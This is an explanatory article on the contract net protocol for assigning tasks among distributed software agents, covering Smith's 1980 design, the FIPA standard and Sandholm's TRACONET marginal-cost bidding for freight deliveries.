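# The contract net protocol and task subcontracting among software agents

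## Why distributed programs needed a way to assign tasks

The contract net protocol is a set of rules by which programs on separate computers share out work. A program that has a task to assign announces it to the others. Programs able to do the task reply with bids, and the announcer awards the task to the most suitable bidder. The winner may then split the task and hand out the pieces in the same way. Reid G. Smith, a researcher at Canada's Defence Research Establishment Atlantic, published the full protocol in 1980. It is a starting point for later work on how software agents commit to tasks, withdraw from them and pass them on.

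The idea dates from a period when small computers were becoming cheap. A string of minicomputers cost about a quarter as much as big machines of comparable power, according to Business Week's *Where minicomputers do all of the job* (1973). *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) suggested that getting twenty medium-sized machines to work together might well be easier than building one machine with twenty times the capacity, or even ten. But a group of machines working together needed a way to decide which machine would do each task.

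### Distributed problem solving

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, calls the setting distributed problem solving. A problem goes to a collection of "knowledge-sources", pieces of code that each hold some expertise, such as a procedure or a set of if-then rules. They sit on separate processors, which he calls nodes. His definition and the assumptions that go with it come to four conditions:

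- No node has enough information to solve the whole problem, so the nodes have to exchange information.
- There is no global control and no global store of data.
- The nodes are loosely coupled, which means that they spend most of their time computing and little of it communicating.
- The nodes share no memory. Whatever one node needs from another has to arrive in a message.

Smith's running example is a network of sensors and processors that builds a moving map of vehicle traffic over a wide area. Neither kind of node could draw the map alone, because a sensor node picks up signals only from its own surroundings and has little computing power, while a processing node has the computing power but no sensors.

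Davis and Smith point out that processors produce data faster than networks can send it over any substantial distance, so nodes that communicate constantly will saturate the channel and then stand idle. This is why the nodes are loosely coupled, and why tasks should be fairly independent of one another and fairly large. Sending out a task as small as a simple sum and returning the answer would probably take more effort than doing the sum.

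Davis and Smith distinguished distributed problem solving from distributed processing, an older practice in which a company might run payroll on one machine, order entry on another and process control on a third. In distributed processing, the designers know the jobs beforehand and can plan a fixed distribution. In distributed problem solving, the system itself breaks the problem into parts, so nobody can assign the tasks in advance because they do not exist until the program is running.

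### The connection problem

Nodes with tasks to assign must find the idle nodes best suited to them while the work is under way. Smith calls this the connection problem and divides it into resource allocation and focus.

Resource allocation means balancing the load across nodes. If three nodes have queues of work while ten sit idle, the system loses most of the speed its extra processors could have provided.

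Focus means choosing which tasks to pursue and which knowledge source to use on each. It matters for problems with no well-defined method of solution, which are the kind artificial intelligence mostly deals with. A program searching for a solution generates many tasks, and a large share lead nowhere. Suppose each task gives rise to ten more. The third round produces a thousand tasks, and if five knowledge sources might suit each task, there are five thousand pairings to consider. A system that balanced its load perfectly could still keep every node busy on dead ends. Putting a priority number on each task doesn't help much either. Smith objects that this assumes all nodes agree on what is important and that importance fits on a single scale.

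A central assigner, a single node that keeps track of all the others and hands out all the work, could handle both parts. Davis and Smith grant that a node with a view of the whole system can ensure that every task eventually gets attention, that nodes seldom wait for one another's results, and that the processing power matches the tasks.

A single node that assigns every task becomes a bottleneck as the network grows. Suppose it needs a twentieth of a second for each decision, and the other nodes finish each task in two seconds and then ask for another. It can make twenty decisions a second, which keeps forty nodes busy. In a network of sixty, about twenty would be waiting for instructions at any moment, so the nodes beyond the fortieth would not increase the amount of work done. Davis and Smith argue more generally that requests for decisions about what to do next would eventually arrive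 faster than one node could process them. The failure of that node would also stop the whole system.

This objection matters less when tasks take longer. If each took twenty seconds instead of two, the same assigner could serve four hundred nodes. But an assigner that makes better decisions by comparing the position, equipment and data of every node will need more than a twentieth of a second for each assignment. It will also need a steady stream of messages to keep its information about the network up to date.

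Davis and Smith acknowledge that giving up the central assigner also creates problems. When every node decides on the basis of its own limited view, two nodes may do the same work, compete for the same resource, or undo each other's results. Complete information everywhere would prevent this, but the network could not carry the traffic. They think the approach can work because solving one subproblem usually affects only a few others, so a node can do without knowing most of what happens elsewhere. They do not claim that this guarantees coordinated behaviour, and they describe their own mechanisms as an initial step towards it.

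### Managers, contractors and negotiation

Davis and Smith took their model from a group of human experts working on a large job. An expert who meets a task too big for one person splits it and looks for colleagues to take the pieces. If the task lies outside his field, he looks for a better-qualified colleague. If he knows who the right person is, he asks them directly. Otherwise, he describes the task to the whole group and chooses among the volunteers.

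In the contract net, each side of such an arrangement has a role. The **manager** gives out a task, monitors its execution and processes the result. The **contractor** is responsible for carrying it out. A contract is the link between two nodes for one task.

Any node can be a manager or a contractor, depending on the task. Say that node A awards node B the job of mapping the traffic in one district. B splits the district in two and awards the halves to C and D. B is now both A's contractor and the manager of C and D. While it waits for their results, B can take on unrelated work from a fifth node, which Smith counts as an advantage over schemes that leave a node idle once it has contracted its task out. The tasks create a hierarchy of control, with A above B and B above C and D, which lasts only until the tasks are done. The principal, at the top of any such chain, is the person or agent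 for whom the whole job is done. For Davis and Smith's experts, the principal is the customer outside the group.

Manager and contractor find each other by negotiation, a word that suggests haggling. Smith means something more specific by it, with four features:

- It is a local process, with no central control.
- Information passes in both directions.
- Each party evaluates the information from its own perspective.
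- Agreement comes about by mutual selection: each side chooses the other.

The traffic network shows why the separate perspectives matter. A manager collecting sensor data needs contractors that are spread well over its area and have a variety of sensors. A sensor node is best served by the nearest manager, because communication problems are fewer over short distances. A single ranking of nodes could not capture both preferences. Under Smith's scheme, each sensor node ranks the managers' announcements by distance and bids to the nearest manager, and each manager then picks a set of bidders that covers its area.

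Mutual selection also lets both sides wait. In a contract net, a manager that finds all the bids unsatisfactory may wait for better ones, and an idle node may pass over every available task. Davis and Smith describe most earlier systems as choosing the best option available at that moment.

### The forerunner at Irvine

Smith credits the idea of bidding among computers to an earlier project, the Distributed Computing System (DCS), which David Farber and his students built at the University of California, Irvine. Smith knew the system from two papers that the team published in 1972 and 1973. According to History of Computer Communications' *Token Ring and David Farber, UC Irvine and the NSF 1969-1974*, Farber wanted to know how far he could decentralize a computing environment, with no vulnerable point in the communications, the processing or the software. *The design of a distributed computing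 system* gives the practical aim as reliable service at fairly low cost, in which the remaining components take over the workload of one that fails.

Mockapetris and Farber (1978), in *Experience with the Distributed Computer System (DCS)*, describe three identical 16-bit minicomputers connected by a ring of cable. Programs communicated only through messages. Each message carried the name of the program it was for, and the sender did not need to know which machine that program was running on. It therefore made little difference to the rest of the system where a program ran, so a program could be assigned to whichever machine had room.

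The DCS used bidding to choose which machine would run a program. According to Smith, a request for quotation contained only the program's name and the amount of memory it needed, and a bid stated how much spare memory a machine had. Memory was scarce enough that if two users opened the text editor, the system tried to run both copies on the same machine so that they could share one block of code.

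Business Week gave a more detailed description of the DCS in July 1973. It reported that the machines quoted a price, in dollars or some other unit of charge, and that the user picked the cheapest. A machine might send several bids for different response times. It might also bid for a job beyond its capacity and "subcontract" part of the work to another machine at a lower price, an arrangement that later became central to the contract net. Auerbach (2020), who had learned about the system from one of Farber's students, also recalled in the mailing-list post *Dave Farber's DCS* that the machines replied with a cost.

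Smith's version is probably the better guide to what the published design specified, since he worked from the team's own papers. The magazine described a system that was not yet in full operation, and Auerbach gave a secondhand account decades later. The accounts would agree if the machines calculated their prices from their free memory, but that is a guess. In any case, the bids were easy to compare because each consisted of an amount of memory or a price, possibly with a response time.

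Smith treats spare memory as one of many things that can make a node suitable for a task, and which of them matters depends on the task. His main addition is to let the manager state what kind of information it needs and have bidders describe their relevant capabilities in reply. A bid for sensor work, for example, can list the positions and types of sensors, which a figure for free memory could not convey. He regards load balancing, the purpose of the DCS bids, as a special case of the connection problem.

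Smith also let a contract net manager award a task as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives, without waiting for the deadline, and he reports that this shortens the average negotiation compared with the DCS. The DCS had contracts notarized centrally, even though it was meant to have no centre, and Smith removed this step. Some of his changes were trade-offs. For example, DCS machines could refuse an award, but Smith gave that up for ordinary awards to save messages.

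### From a one-page note to a protocol

The contract net first appeared in print as a single page in the proceedings of the 1977 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. *The Contract Net* (Smith, 1977) presented it as a formalism for controlling distributed problem solving. *A Framework for Distributed Problem Solving* (Smith, 1979), a six-page paper at the same conference two years later, described task distribution as mutual selection, a discussion between a node with a task and a group of nodes that might be able to execute it. The December 1980 article in *IEEE Transactions on Computers* added the full specification, including a formal grammar for the messages.

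The evidence behind the specification was modest. Smith had written CNET, a program that simulated a contract net, and the traffic-sensing example comes from one of its runs. He reports that, in his experience with CNET, the bidding rules performed well, but he calls his choices about the negotiation process tentative and says they need detailed analysis.

### Cooperative and self-interested agents

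Smith writes of nodes, which later writers usually call agents. Davis and Smith explicitly assume "benevolent" problem solving, by systems entirely willing to accommodate one another. One designer or team builds the whole network for a single purpose. Agents that share the system's goal are **cooperative**. The sensor node that ranks managers by distance is still cooperative, because a reliable link to its manager improves the map.

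**Self-interested** agents each pursue their own payoff. One would expect them where different owners connect their machines, but Davis and Smith deliberately leave aside how to enforce cooperation between potentially incompatible parties. In a cooperative net, a manager can assume that a bid is honest, though it may be mistaken. A self-interested bidder, however, may gain by overstating its abilities or its costs, and it may want to drop a task when a more profitable one turns up.

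An **LLM agent** is a program in which a large language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text) chooses actions and calls tools to carry out a task. An **orchestrator** is an LLM agent or ordinary program that divides a job and assigns the parts to other agents. In Smith's terms, it is a manager.

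## How the contract net protocol works

Every message in a contract net has named slots, each for one kind of information. Smith illustrates them with the signal task, which arises while the traffic-sensing network is organizing itself. In Davis and Smith's description, a monitor node, which will later put together the complete traffic map, first splits the region into areas and awards each one to an area contractor. The area contractors award the work of grouping related signals to other nodes. These group contractors are processing nodes, so they need sensor nodes to send them signal features, such as the frequency and strength of the noise a vehicle makes. Collecting those features is the signal task, and each group contractor becomes a manager to assign it.

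### Announcement, bid and award

Node 25 is one of these managers. It broadcasts a task announcement to all the other nodes, with a contract number (22-3-1) that later messages about the same contract repeat. The announcement has four main slots:

| Slot | Contents in the signal task | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Task abstraction | The task type, "signal", and the manager's position | Lets a node rank the task against others without a full description |
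| Eligibility specification | The node must have a sensor and must be in area A | Prevents bids that the manager would clearly reject |
| Bid specification | The bidder's position, and the name and type of each of its sensors | Makes bids short and easy to compare |
| Expiration time | 17:30 GMT on 28 February 1979 | Sets a deadline for bids |

The contents of a task announcement depend on the task. In another of Davis and Smith's examples, a node needs a Fourier transform, a calculation that breaks a signal down into its frequencies. Only nodes with the right equipment may bid, and the bid specification requires only the time by which the bidder could finish.

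A manager can address an announcement to one node or a few instead of broadcasting it, so that the others can ignore the message after reading the address. Smith calls this focused addressing. It is useful when the manager has the names of the right nodes. If it has only a description of them, it can put that in the eligibility specification.

Node 42 replies to the signal announcement with a bid that gives its position and lists two sensors of type S (S1 and S2) and one of type T (T1). Node 25 then sends an award that tells node 42 to supply data from S1 and S2. Smith doesn't explain why the award leaves out T1. The manager is choosing a set of contractors for their combined coverage, so it may already have had enough sensors of type T. The coordinates in the messages look like placeholders, since they put the two nodes more than 2,000 kilometres apart in what should be a single area.

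A bid can also contain requests. A node that lacks a program for the task can still bid and request the program, which the manager then sends with the award. A node can request only things that a message can carry, so it can't request a sensor. It also can't request a program that the announcement required bidders to have already.

The nodes have to understand what the slots contain, so Smith gives them a common internode language made up of simple statements about objects and their attributes. CNET, his simulator, supplies general terms such as "task" and "procedure". For each problem, the user has to add terms such as "sensor" and decide what goes into each slot, which Smith describes as difficult. Once two nodes have a contract, they can switch to a shorthand that the others don't need to understand.

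### When a node may bid and how a manager chooses

A node keeps listening for announcements while it works. When one arrives, the node checks whether it is eligible and, if so, adds the task to a ranked list of unexpired announcements, with a separate list for each type of task. It cannot bid until it finishes its current task.

An idle node can submit one bid each time a new announcement arrives or the deadline of an earlier one comes up, or it can wait for a better announcement. Suppose an idle sensor node receives an announcement from a manager 40 kilometres away, with a deadline of 17:30. At 17:10 it receives another from a manager only 15 kilometres away, with a deadline of 17:45. Under the rule for the signal task, the node waits and bids to the nearer manager just before 17:45. By then the first manager's deadline has passed, so the node can no longer bid for that task.

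The manager ranks bids as they arrive. If one is satisfactory, the manager awards the contract immediately. Otherwise it waits until the deadline, when it can choose the best bidder or bidders, or announce the task again, either right away or after a delay. What counts as satisfactory depends on the task, so Smith leaves the user to write a procedure that decides this.

The user can write such a procedure for nearly every decision in the protocol. Where the user writes none, CNET falls back on these rules:

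| Decision | Default in CNET |
|---|---|
| How to offer a new task | Announce it to all nodes, with the task type and a standard deadline |
| How to rank announcements | Put the most recent first |
| Whether to bid | No default |
| How to rank bids | Put the bids that require the least extra information first |
| What to do at the deadline | Choose the bidder that requires the least, or the first bidder if there is a tie. If there are no bids, announce the task again |
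| What to do with a report | Add its contents to the results of the contract |

CNET puts recent announcements first because older tasks are more likely to have gone to another node. By default, it favours bids from nodes that already have what they need, so the manager has less information to send. This default ranking is not based on how well a node would do the work, so a contract net selects for skill, position or speed only if its user has written rules to do so.

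### Reports and termination

A contractor keeps a new contract in a queue until its processor is free. If the contractor later has to wait for something, such as another node's result, it suspends the contract and works on the next one in the queue.

The contractor sends a final report when it completes the task. It can also send interim reports, which are useful when the manager needs results one at a time. In that case, the contractor reports a result, pauses, and looks for the next one only when the manager tells it to continue. The manager can end a contract early with a termination message, which also ends any subcontracts.

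The signal example stops at the award. Smith (1980), in *Applications of the Contract Net Framework*, follows contracts to completion in a second example, the N queens problem. The aim is to place N queens on an N-by-N chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. With eight queens, the first processor creates eight tasks, each a board with one queen in the first column. Each contractor tries the safe squares in the next column and announces the resulting boards as new tasks. A contractor that places the last queen reports success and includes the finished board, while one that finds no safe square reports failure. Once a manager has collected enough solutions, it sends termination messages to its contractors and reports to its own manager.

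Most of the slots in this example can be empty. If every processor already has the program for extending a board, the announcement needs no eligibility or bid specification. A bid then means only that the processor is willing, and the first bidder gets the task.

The announcement states how many queens are already on the board, which lets the processors shape the search without a central controller. If they prefer boards with few queens, they will generally work through the boards with a given number of queens before moving on to boards with more, a strategy known as breadth-first search.

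### Messages for special situations

Smith's formal grammar has ten types of problem-solving message. A basic system needs only four: announcement, bid, award and report. The other six, including termination, are optional, so a manager in a basic system may have no way to stop a contractor.

Some of the additions deal with problems in the ordinary procedure. For example, a manager that receives no bids can't tell why. All the suitable nodes may be busy, an idle node may rank other tasks higher, or there may be no node that can do the work. Announcing the task again makes sense in the first two cases but is pointless in the third.

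A manager that receives no bids can find out why by asking for immediate response bids. Nodes then answer at once, even if they are working. A node that can't or won't take the task replies BUSY, INELIGIBLE or LOW RANKING. If all the nodes are busy, the manager can try again later. If none is eligible, it can relax its requirements. If they all rank the task low, it can wait for them to finish the tasks they rank higher. The manager can also do the task itself when it is next idle.

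When the manager already knows which node should do a task, it can save time by sending a directed award, without an announcement or bids. Because the receiving node has not bid on the task, the protocol lets it reply with an acceptance or a refusal. It must refuse if it is ineligible or lacks the template, which is the set of procedures for handling that type of task. Otherwise it can accept or refuse, and the default in CNET is to accept. A refusal includes the reason, and by default the manager then announces the task in the usual way. A node that needs only a piece of information can send a request message without contracting, and another node answers with an information message.

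When nearly every node in the net is busy, task announcements get few replies and mostly take up space on the communication channel. An idle node can instead start the exchange by sending a node available message, which lists what the node can do, what kind of task it will accept and how long the offer stands. A manager that receives the message checks whether any of its waiting tasks meets the node's conditions, and then whether the node meets the task's conditions. If both checks succeed, the manager sends the node a directed award.

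A manager with several matching tasks chooses the oldest, which has the least chance of finding a contractor in the ordinary way. Managers also keep a list of volunteers and check it before announcing a new task. If several volunteers are suitable, the manager picks the most recent, which is the least likely to have found work elsewhere. Nodes in CNET switch between announcements and node available messages depending on how their own announcements have fared. Smith calls this scheme rudimentary.

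### Trade-offs in the bidding rules

An idle node can bid for a second task before it receives the result of its first bid, so it may win several tasks at once. In CNET, the node must process them in the order they arrive. This can leave one node with a queue while others are idle. An urgent task can also get stuck behind trivial ones, because a node in CNET does not interrupt work it has started. Smith was considering whether to allow interruptions, but he had not decided what should justify one or how nodes would express it in their common language.

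He discusses three ways to prevent or reduce these problems, each with a cost:

- Nodes could refuse awards. This would add at least one message to every contract, and more if several bidders refused in turn.
- Nodes could have only one bid outstanding at a time. A losing bidder would then sit idle until the deadline passed, only to start again.
- Managers could tell losing bidders that they had lost. This would shorten the wait, but only when the award came before the deadline. If ten nodes bid for every task, the manager would send nine rejections for each award.

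Smith preferred to send fewer messages. He called his choices tentative because he was more interested in what information nodes need to exchange than in these aspects of the negotiation.

Davis and Smith point out a limitation that remains whichever of these rules is used. Suppose managers A and B each have one task, and nodes X and Y have bid for both. A rates X's bid at 0.9 and Y's at 0.8. B rates X's at 0.8 and Y's at only 0.2. Both managers prefer X, but it would be better for A to choose Y and B to choose X, for a total rating of 1.6, than for A to choose X and B to choose Y, for a total of 1.1. Under CNET's rules, X would win both tasks and queue one of them, while Y would get neither.

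The managers could avoid this only by exchanging a great deal of information before every award. A similar problem arises because a better bid or a more suitable task can turn up just after a node has made its choice. Davis and Smith conclude that the protocol can't guarantee the best matching, and say they were aiming only for an appropriate one. They report that a small set of experiments showed no serious loss of performance, but give no figures.

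### Evidence and suitable problems

Smith's paper demonstrates the protocol only in simulation and doesn't measure it against a central assigner or any other way of distributing tasks. The sensing example shows that the messages can organize a network, but not how quickly or how well they do so compared with other methods. Davis and Smith acknowledge that they chose the example's assumptions carefully, and that some were atypical, to show several features of the protocol in one short example. They also assumed that the low-level signal processing already worked.

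The search paper does contain estimates of performance, but Smith derived them mathematically instead of measuring them. He considers a search tree in which every point has *b* branches and the tree is *d* levels deep. Counting the starting point, the tree has *n* points, where

*n* = (*b*^(*d*+1) − 1) / (*b* − 1)

A single processor has to generate *n* − 1 of them one after another. With enough processors, each new point can go straight to another processor, which starts on its branches while the first continues. If *c* is the time needed to hand over a point divided by the time needed to generate one, the speedup for searching the whole tree is approximately

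speedup ≈ (*n* − 1) / (*b* × *d* + (*d* − 1) × *c*)

In a search tree with ten branches at each point and three levels, which has 1,111 points, the search runs 37 times as fast as on one processor if handing over a point takes no time. The speedup falls to about 22 if a handover takes ten times as long as generating a point, and to just under 5 if it takes a hundred times as long. If it takes a thousand times as long, the network needs nearly twice as much time as a single machine. These figures assume that a processor is always free and that every point takes equally long to generate. They show how performance changes with communication time, but a real network might do worse.

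The formula quantifies the need for fairly large tasks. Smith says the protocol is best suited to problems that divide naturally into a hierarchy of tasks, as a search does, or into levels of data, as when a system extracts signals from raw sound, uses the signals to identify vehicles and then maps the vehicles. Such problems break into fairly independent subtasks, which loose coupling requires.

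Davis and Smith add that the full negotiation is most useful when the choice of node or expertise for a task matters a great deal and nobody can tell in advance which will be right. In the queens problem, any processor with the program can handle a task, so the protocol serves mainly to spread the work and avoid bottlenecks.

They also note that the contract net covers only the distribution of tasks. A system still has to split the problem beforehand and combine the results afterwards. They write that people can easily recognize a good or bad way of splitting a problem once someone has done it, but that there are few principles for finding a good one. If a manager divides a job badly, choosing the best contractors won't fix the division.

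### The FIPA standard

The contract net later became an industry standard. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a Geneva-registered association of companies and universities, published specifications so that software agents from different developers could work together. FIPA (2002) describes its Contract Net Interaction Protocol as a minor modification of the original that adds messages for rejection and confirmation. The manager becomes the "initiator" and the potential contractors become "participants". The messages correspond roughly as follows:

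| Purpose | 1980 protocol | 2002 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a task | Task announcement | cfp (call for proposals) |
| Apply for it | Bid | propose |
| Decline to apply | Only through an immediate response bid | refuse |
| Assign the task | Award | accept-proposal |
| Turn down a bidder | None | reject-proposal |
| Return a result | Final report | inform-done or inform-result |
| Report a failure | Final report | failure |
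| Return a partial result | Interim report | None |
| End a contract early | Termination | cancel |
| Reply to an unintelligible message | None | not-understood |
| Assign a task without bids | Directed award | None |
| Look for work | Node available | None |

Other FIPA protocols provide some of the missing functions. The Request protocol, for example, lets one agent ask another to perform an action, and the other can agree or refuse, much as with a directed award. The Query protocol covers simple requests for information.

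Smith chose to save messages by not notifying losing bidders. Under the standard, however, an agent that receives a call for proposals must either propose or refuse, and the manager must answer every proposal. Suppose a manager calls on eight agents. Three refuse, five send proposals, and the manager accepts one. The three refusals and four rejections add seven messages that Smith's basic procedure would not have needed. From these messages, the manager learns which agents are unavailable, and the losing bidders learn that they are free to look for other work.

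In Smith's version, a manager can award the task before the deadline, as soon as a good bid arrives, and a late bid does little harm. Under the FIPA standard, the manager evaluates proposals after the deadline and automatically rejects any that arrive late. FIPA included the deadline so that a manager would not wait indefinitely for an agent that never replies.

The standard is less specific about what the messages contain. A call for proposals describes the task and any conditions on carrying it out, but it has no separate slots for eligibility or for the form of a bid. A proposal states the bidder's own conditions, such as a price or a completion time. FIPA assumes the manager wants to optimize some function, usually price but possibly speed or a fair distribution of tasks. The manager can accept several proposals, so it could still assemble a group of sensors that covers an area. The standard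 doesn't restrict bidding to idle agents.

A FIPA cancel message is also weaker than Smith's termination message, which makes the contractor stop work. It means that the manager no longer wants to continue and that the interaction should end in a way acceptable to both sides. The contractor replies either that it has ended the interaction or that the cancellation has failed. FIPA explicitly leaves open what should happen to actions already under way, and it does not deal with nested protocols, which arise when a contractor issues its own call for proposals.

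A second specification, the Iterated Contract Net, allows several rounds of bidding. After the first round, the manager can accept one or more proposals, or it can send a revised call to some of the bidders and reject the rest. A manager that finds every price too high might relax the completion date and ask the two cheapest bidders for new offers. The process ends when the manager accepts a proposal or rejects them all without issuing a new call, or when every remaining agent refuses to bid. In 1981, Davis and Smith said they were exploring how nodes might negotiate the content of a task as well as who would do it. The iterated version allows a limited form of this, in which only the manager can revise the call and bidders can only make new proposals or refuse.

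## Bids as cost estimates

In Smith's signal task, node 42 bid by listing its position and its sensors. The protocol leaves the user to decide when a node should bid and which bid a manager should accept. Vidal points out in *Contract Net Task Allocation* that it also doesn't specify how much an agent should bid. He suggests, as a simple option, bidding the marginal cost of the task, which is the cost of the agent's plan with the task minus the cost of its plan without it.

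*An Implementation of the Contract Net Protocol Based on Marginal Cost Calculations* (Sandholm, 1993) applies this idea to road freight. Its system, TRACONET (Transportation Cooperation Net), lets the dispatch centres of different companies trade deliveries automatically. Each centre has its own agent, which is designed to lower that centre's costs, so the agents are self-interested, unlike the nodes in the traffic-sensing network.

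### How TRACONET calculates a price

Each centre is responsible for the deliveries from certain factories and has its own vehicles. The vehicles differ in cost per kilometre, the length and duration of the routes they can drive, and the weight and volume they can carry. The centres' areas overlap, so several centres could often handle the same delivery. Each program first plans routes for its own deliveries, then looks for trades.

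Let *f*(*T*) be the cost of the cheapest route plan that covers a set of deliveries *T*. If X is a delivery, or a set of deliveries, that a centre might take on, then

cost of adding X = *f*(current deliveries + X) − *f*(current deliveries)

If X is something the centre already has to deliver, then

saving from removing X = *f*(current deliveries) − *f*(current deliveries − X)

TRACONET's rules for announcing, bidding and awarding follow from these two quantities:

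- A manager announces X with a maximum price, which is its estimate of the saving from removing X.
- A centre that receives the announcement works out its cost of adding X. If the cost is below the maximum price, the centre bids that cost. Otherwise it stays silent.
- After a fixed waiting time, the manager picks the cheapest bid and awards X if the saving from removing it is greater than the bid.

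Suppose delivery X raises the cost of centre A's plan from 160 to 200, and would raise the cost of centre B's plan from 100 to 130. Moving X from A to B saves A 40 and costs B 30, so the total cost falls by 10. Both centres gain if A pays B any price between 30 and 40. The trade would also make sense if A and B belonged to one company, which is why Sandholm says the method works for cooperative agents as well as competing ones.

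A mistake in the announcement does little harm because the announcement does not bind the manager. If A sets the maximum price too low, it may miss a useful bid, and if it sets the price too high, it will have to turn down some bids. Mistakes in the bid or the award are more serious because they can lead to a contract that loses money.

Given the price, A doesn't need any information about B's trucks or routes. This works only because it doesn't matter to A who makes the delivery, as long as the goods arrive. Node 25 needed sensors that covered its area, and a list of prices would not have identified them.

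### Pending bids

In TRACONET, as in the 1980 protocol, an agent can have several bids outstanding at once. This speeds up negotiation, but it means an agent often has to price a task without knowing what other work it will have.

Say that centre B has already bid for another delivery, Y, and has not heard back when the announcement for X arrives. Its plan would cost:

| B's deliveries | Cost of the plan |
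|---|---|
| Current deliveries | 100 |
| Current deliveries and X | 130 |
| Current deliveries and Y | 140 |
| Current deliveries, X and Y | 150 |

If B loses Y, then X costs it 130 − 100 = 30. If B wins Y, a truck will already be going most of the way, and X costs only 150 − 140 = 10. B loses 20 if it bids 10 for X and doesn't get Y. If it bids 30, it can't lose money, but it might lose X to a centre that bids 25, even though B could have done X for 10 if it had won Y.

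Sandholm calls the higher bid safe and the lower one opportunistic. In general, an agent has to consider every set *S* of pending deliveries that it might win, and for each of them calculate

*f*(current deliveries + *S* + X) − *f*(current deliveries + *S*)

An agent with pending bids can calculate the added cost of a new delivery for each set of those bids it might win. The largest result is the safe price, and the smallest is the opportunistic one. Ten pending bids for separate deliveries give 1,024 possible sets, and each set requires two route plans, one with the new delivery and one without it.

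In the published tests, TRACONET agents calculated each bid as if they would win none of their other pending bids. This is quick to calculate and a reasonable approximation in a large network, where any one agent seldom wins. In the example it gives a price of 30, which happens to be safe. But one delivery can also make another more expensive. If taking both X and Y required an extra truck, raising the cost of the plan for both from 150 to 190, X would cost B 50 once it had won Y, and a bid of 30 would lose 20. Sandholm calls the method semi-opportunistic for this reason.

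Managers face the same uncertainty. Suppose A has bid for a delivery Z on the same road as X. If A wins Z, it has to send a truck that way anyway, so giving X to another centre might save it only 15 instead of 40. If A had already paid B 30 to take X, it would be 15 worse off.

A TRACONET agent has to honour its bids, so before making one it checks that its vehicles could handle all the deliveries if it won everything it had bid for. The agent can still lose money on deliveries that pass this check.

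### Imperfect route plans

So far *f* has stood for the cost of the cheapest possible plan, but that plan is very hard to find. A single truck with 15 stops can visit them in about 1.3 trillion different orders, and a dispatch centre also has to decide which truck takes which delivery. Sandholm notes that the time needed for an exact answer grows exponentially. TRACONET therefore used a heuristic, a quick method that finds a reasonable plan but not necessarily the best one. It estimated the cost of adding a delivery by fitting it into the existing routes, and the saving from removing one by taking it out, without rearranging the other deliveries in either case.

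The resulting estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose B's best plan costs 100 without X and 130 with it, but B is using a plan that costs 110. One of its trucks is taking an unnecessary detour that passes near X, so B can fit X in for 22 and bids 22. If B later finds the best plan, X will cost it 30, though it bid only 22. If B's existing routes instead left no convenient gap for X, B would bid more than 30 and might lose a delivery that it should have won. A bid can therefore be honest but wrong, as can an LLM agent's estimate of its chance of success.

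B can't improve its routes during the negotiation, because the costs it used to calculate its outstanding bids would no longer be valid. It has to stop announcing and bidding, wait for an answer to every bid it has sent, and leave the network before it replans, after which it can rejoin.

### The test in Finland

Sandholm tested TRACONET with one week of real vehicle and delivery data from five dispatch centres around Finland. One company owned three of the centres and another owned two. Each centre's program ran on its own workstation and started from a route plan it had made with a heuristic. The programs then negotiated for 30 minutes, and each ran its main loop 100 to 200 times. In each pass, a program handled the bids and awards it had received before sending at most one new announcement, and this order helped prevent congestion.

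The two sides of each contract split the gain equally. The price was halfway between the announced maximum and the contractor's bid, so in the earlier example A would pay B 35 and each would gain 5.

Sandholm reports that the negotiations led to considerable savings in reasonable time. The savings are relative to the centres' initial plans, and better initial plans might have left less to gain. He does not compare the result with what a single program could have achieved by planning all five centres' routes together, so the test does not show how close trading came to the best allocation.

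He also compared letting agents have several announcements and bids pending at once with limiting each agent to one of each. With several pending, an agent's costs fell faster for each pass through the loop, but not steadily, because agents occasionally had to accept awards that had become unprofitable. Other contracts made up for some of these losses within the half hour. Under the limit, every agent's costs fell without ever rising.

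Sandholm concludes that opportunistic pricing speeds up negotiation. His comparison supports this when speed is measured in passes, but less clearly when it is measured in minutes. Agents with several bids pending had more messages to consider in each pass, and he had given them longer time limits, so the agents in the restricted version completed more passes in the same half hour.

The steady fall in the restricted version was not guaranteed either, because an agent could still award a delivery to another centre while waiting for the result of its own bid. Sandholm says that to rule out losses under opportunistic pricing, agents would also have to stop making awards while a bid was pending, which would take even more passes.

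### Deliveries that belong together

The simplest version of TRACONET picks one delivery at random and announces it. Announcing deliveries one at a time can miss good trades, because the cost of a delivery depends on what else is on the truck.

Suppose A has two deliveries to the same distant town. Contracting out one saves A only 5, since its truck still has to go there with the other. Contracting out both saves 80. B has a truck nearby and could take one delivery for 20 or both for 25. If A announces the deliveries separately, its maximum price for each is 5 and B doesn't bid. If A announces them together, B can bid 25, well below A's maximum price of 80.

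Sandholm's remedy is to cluster deliveries, which means announcing several of them as one item that a bidder must take or leave as a whole. Choosing the clusters is itself difficult, so TRACONET used rules of thumb. One of them looks at a delivery and its neighbour on the same route, and pairs them if

saving from removing both > *α* × saving from removing the first alone

where *α* is a constant. If *α* were 4, the two deliveries to the distant town would qualify, since 80 is greater than 4 × 5.

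Clustering also gives a way to describe the agents' progress. Sandholm calls an allocation *k*-optimal if no two agents can profit from a contract that moves *k* tasks at once. In the example, the allocation in which A keeps both deliveries is 1-optimal but not 2-optimal.

An allocation can be 2-optimal without being 1-optimal. Suppose A would save 40 by giving away one delivery and 80 by giving away two. Taking one would cost B 10, because it has room on a truck, but taking two would cost it 200, because it would need a second truck. Moving both deliveries would raise the agents' combined cost by 120, while moving one would lower it by 30, so agents that traded only pairs would miss that saving.

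The centres could also trade larger units, such as a whole truck route with all its deliveries. Trading single deliveries can produce every allocation that trading routes can, and others too, but Sandholm thinks larger units may be preferable when the centres need a result quickly.

### When trading stops too early

Every profitable contract lowers the total cost, and trading stops when no available contract would lower it further. The result may be a local optimum, an allocation that no available contract improves even though a better allocation exists. Vidal writes in *Task Allocation Search* that agents who trade one task at a time will often get stuck in this way.

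TRACONET allowed only contracts between two agents, and a bidder could not reply with a different set of deliveries from the one in the announcement. Sandholm planned in 1993 to extend the protocol to contracts among several agents. In later work he distinguished four types of contract, each of which gets agents out of some local optima that the other three do not:

| Type | What changes hands | Where it helps |
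|---|---|---|
| Original | One task, for a payment | One agent can do a task more cheaply than another |
| Cluster | Several tasks, for a payment | The saving appears only when the tasks move together |
| Swap | One task for another, with a payment to make up any difference | Both trucks are full, so neither centre can take a delivery until it has given one up |
| Multi-agent | Tasks among three or more agents | A's delivery suits B, B's suits C and C's suits A, but all their trucks are full |

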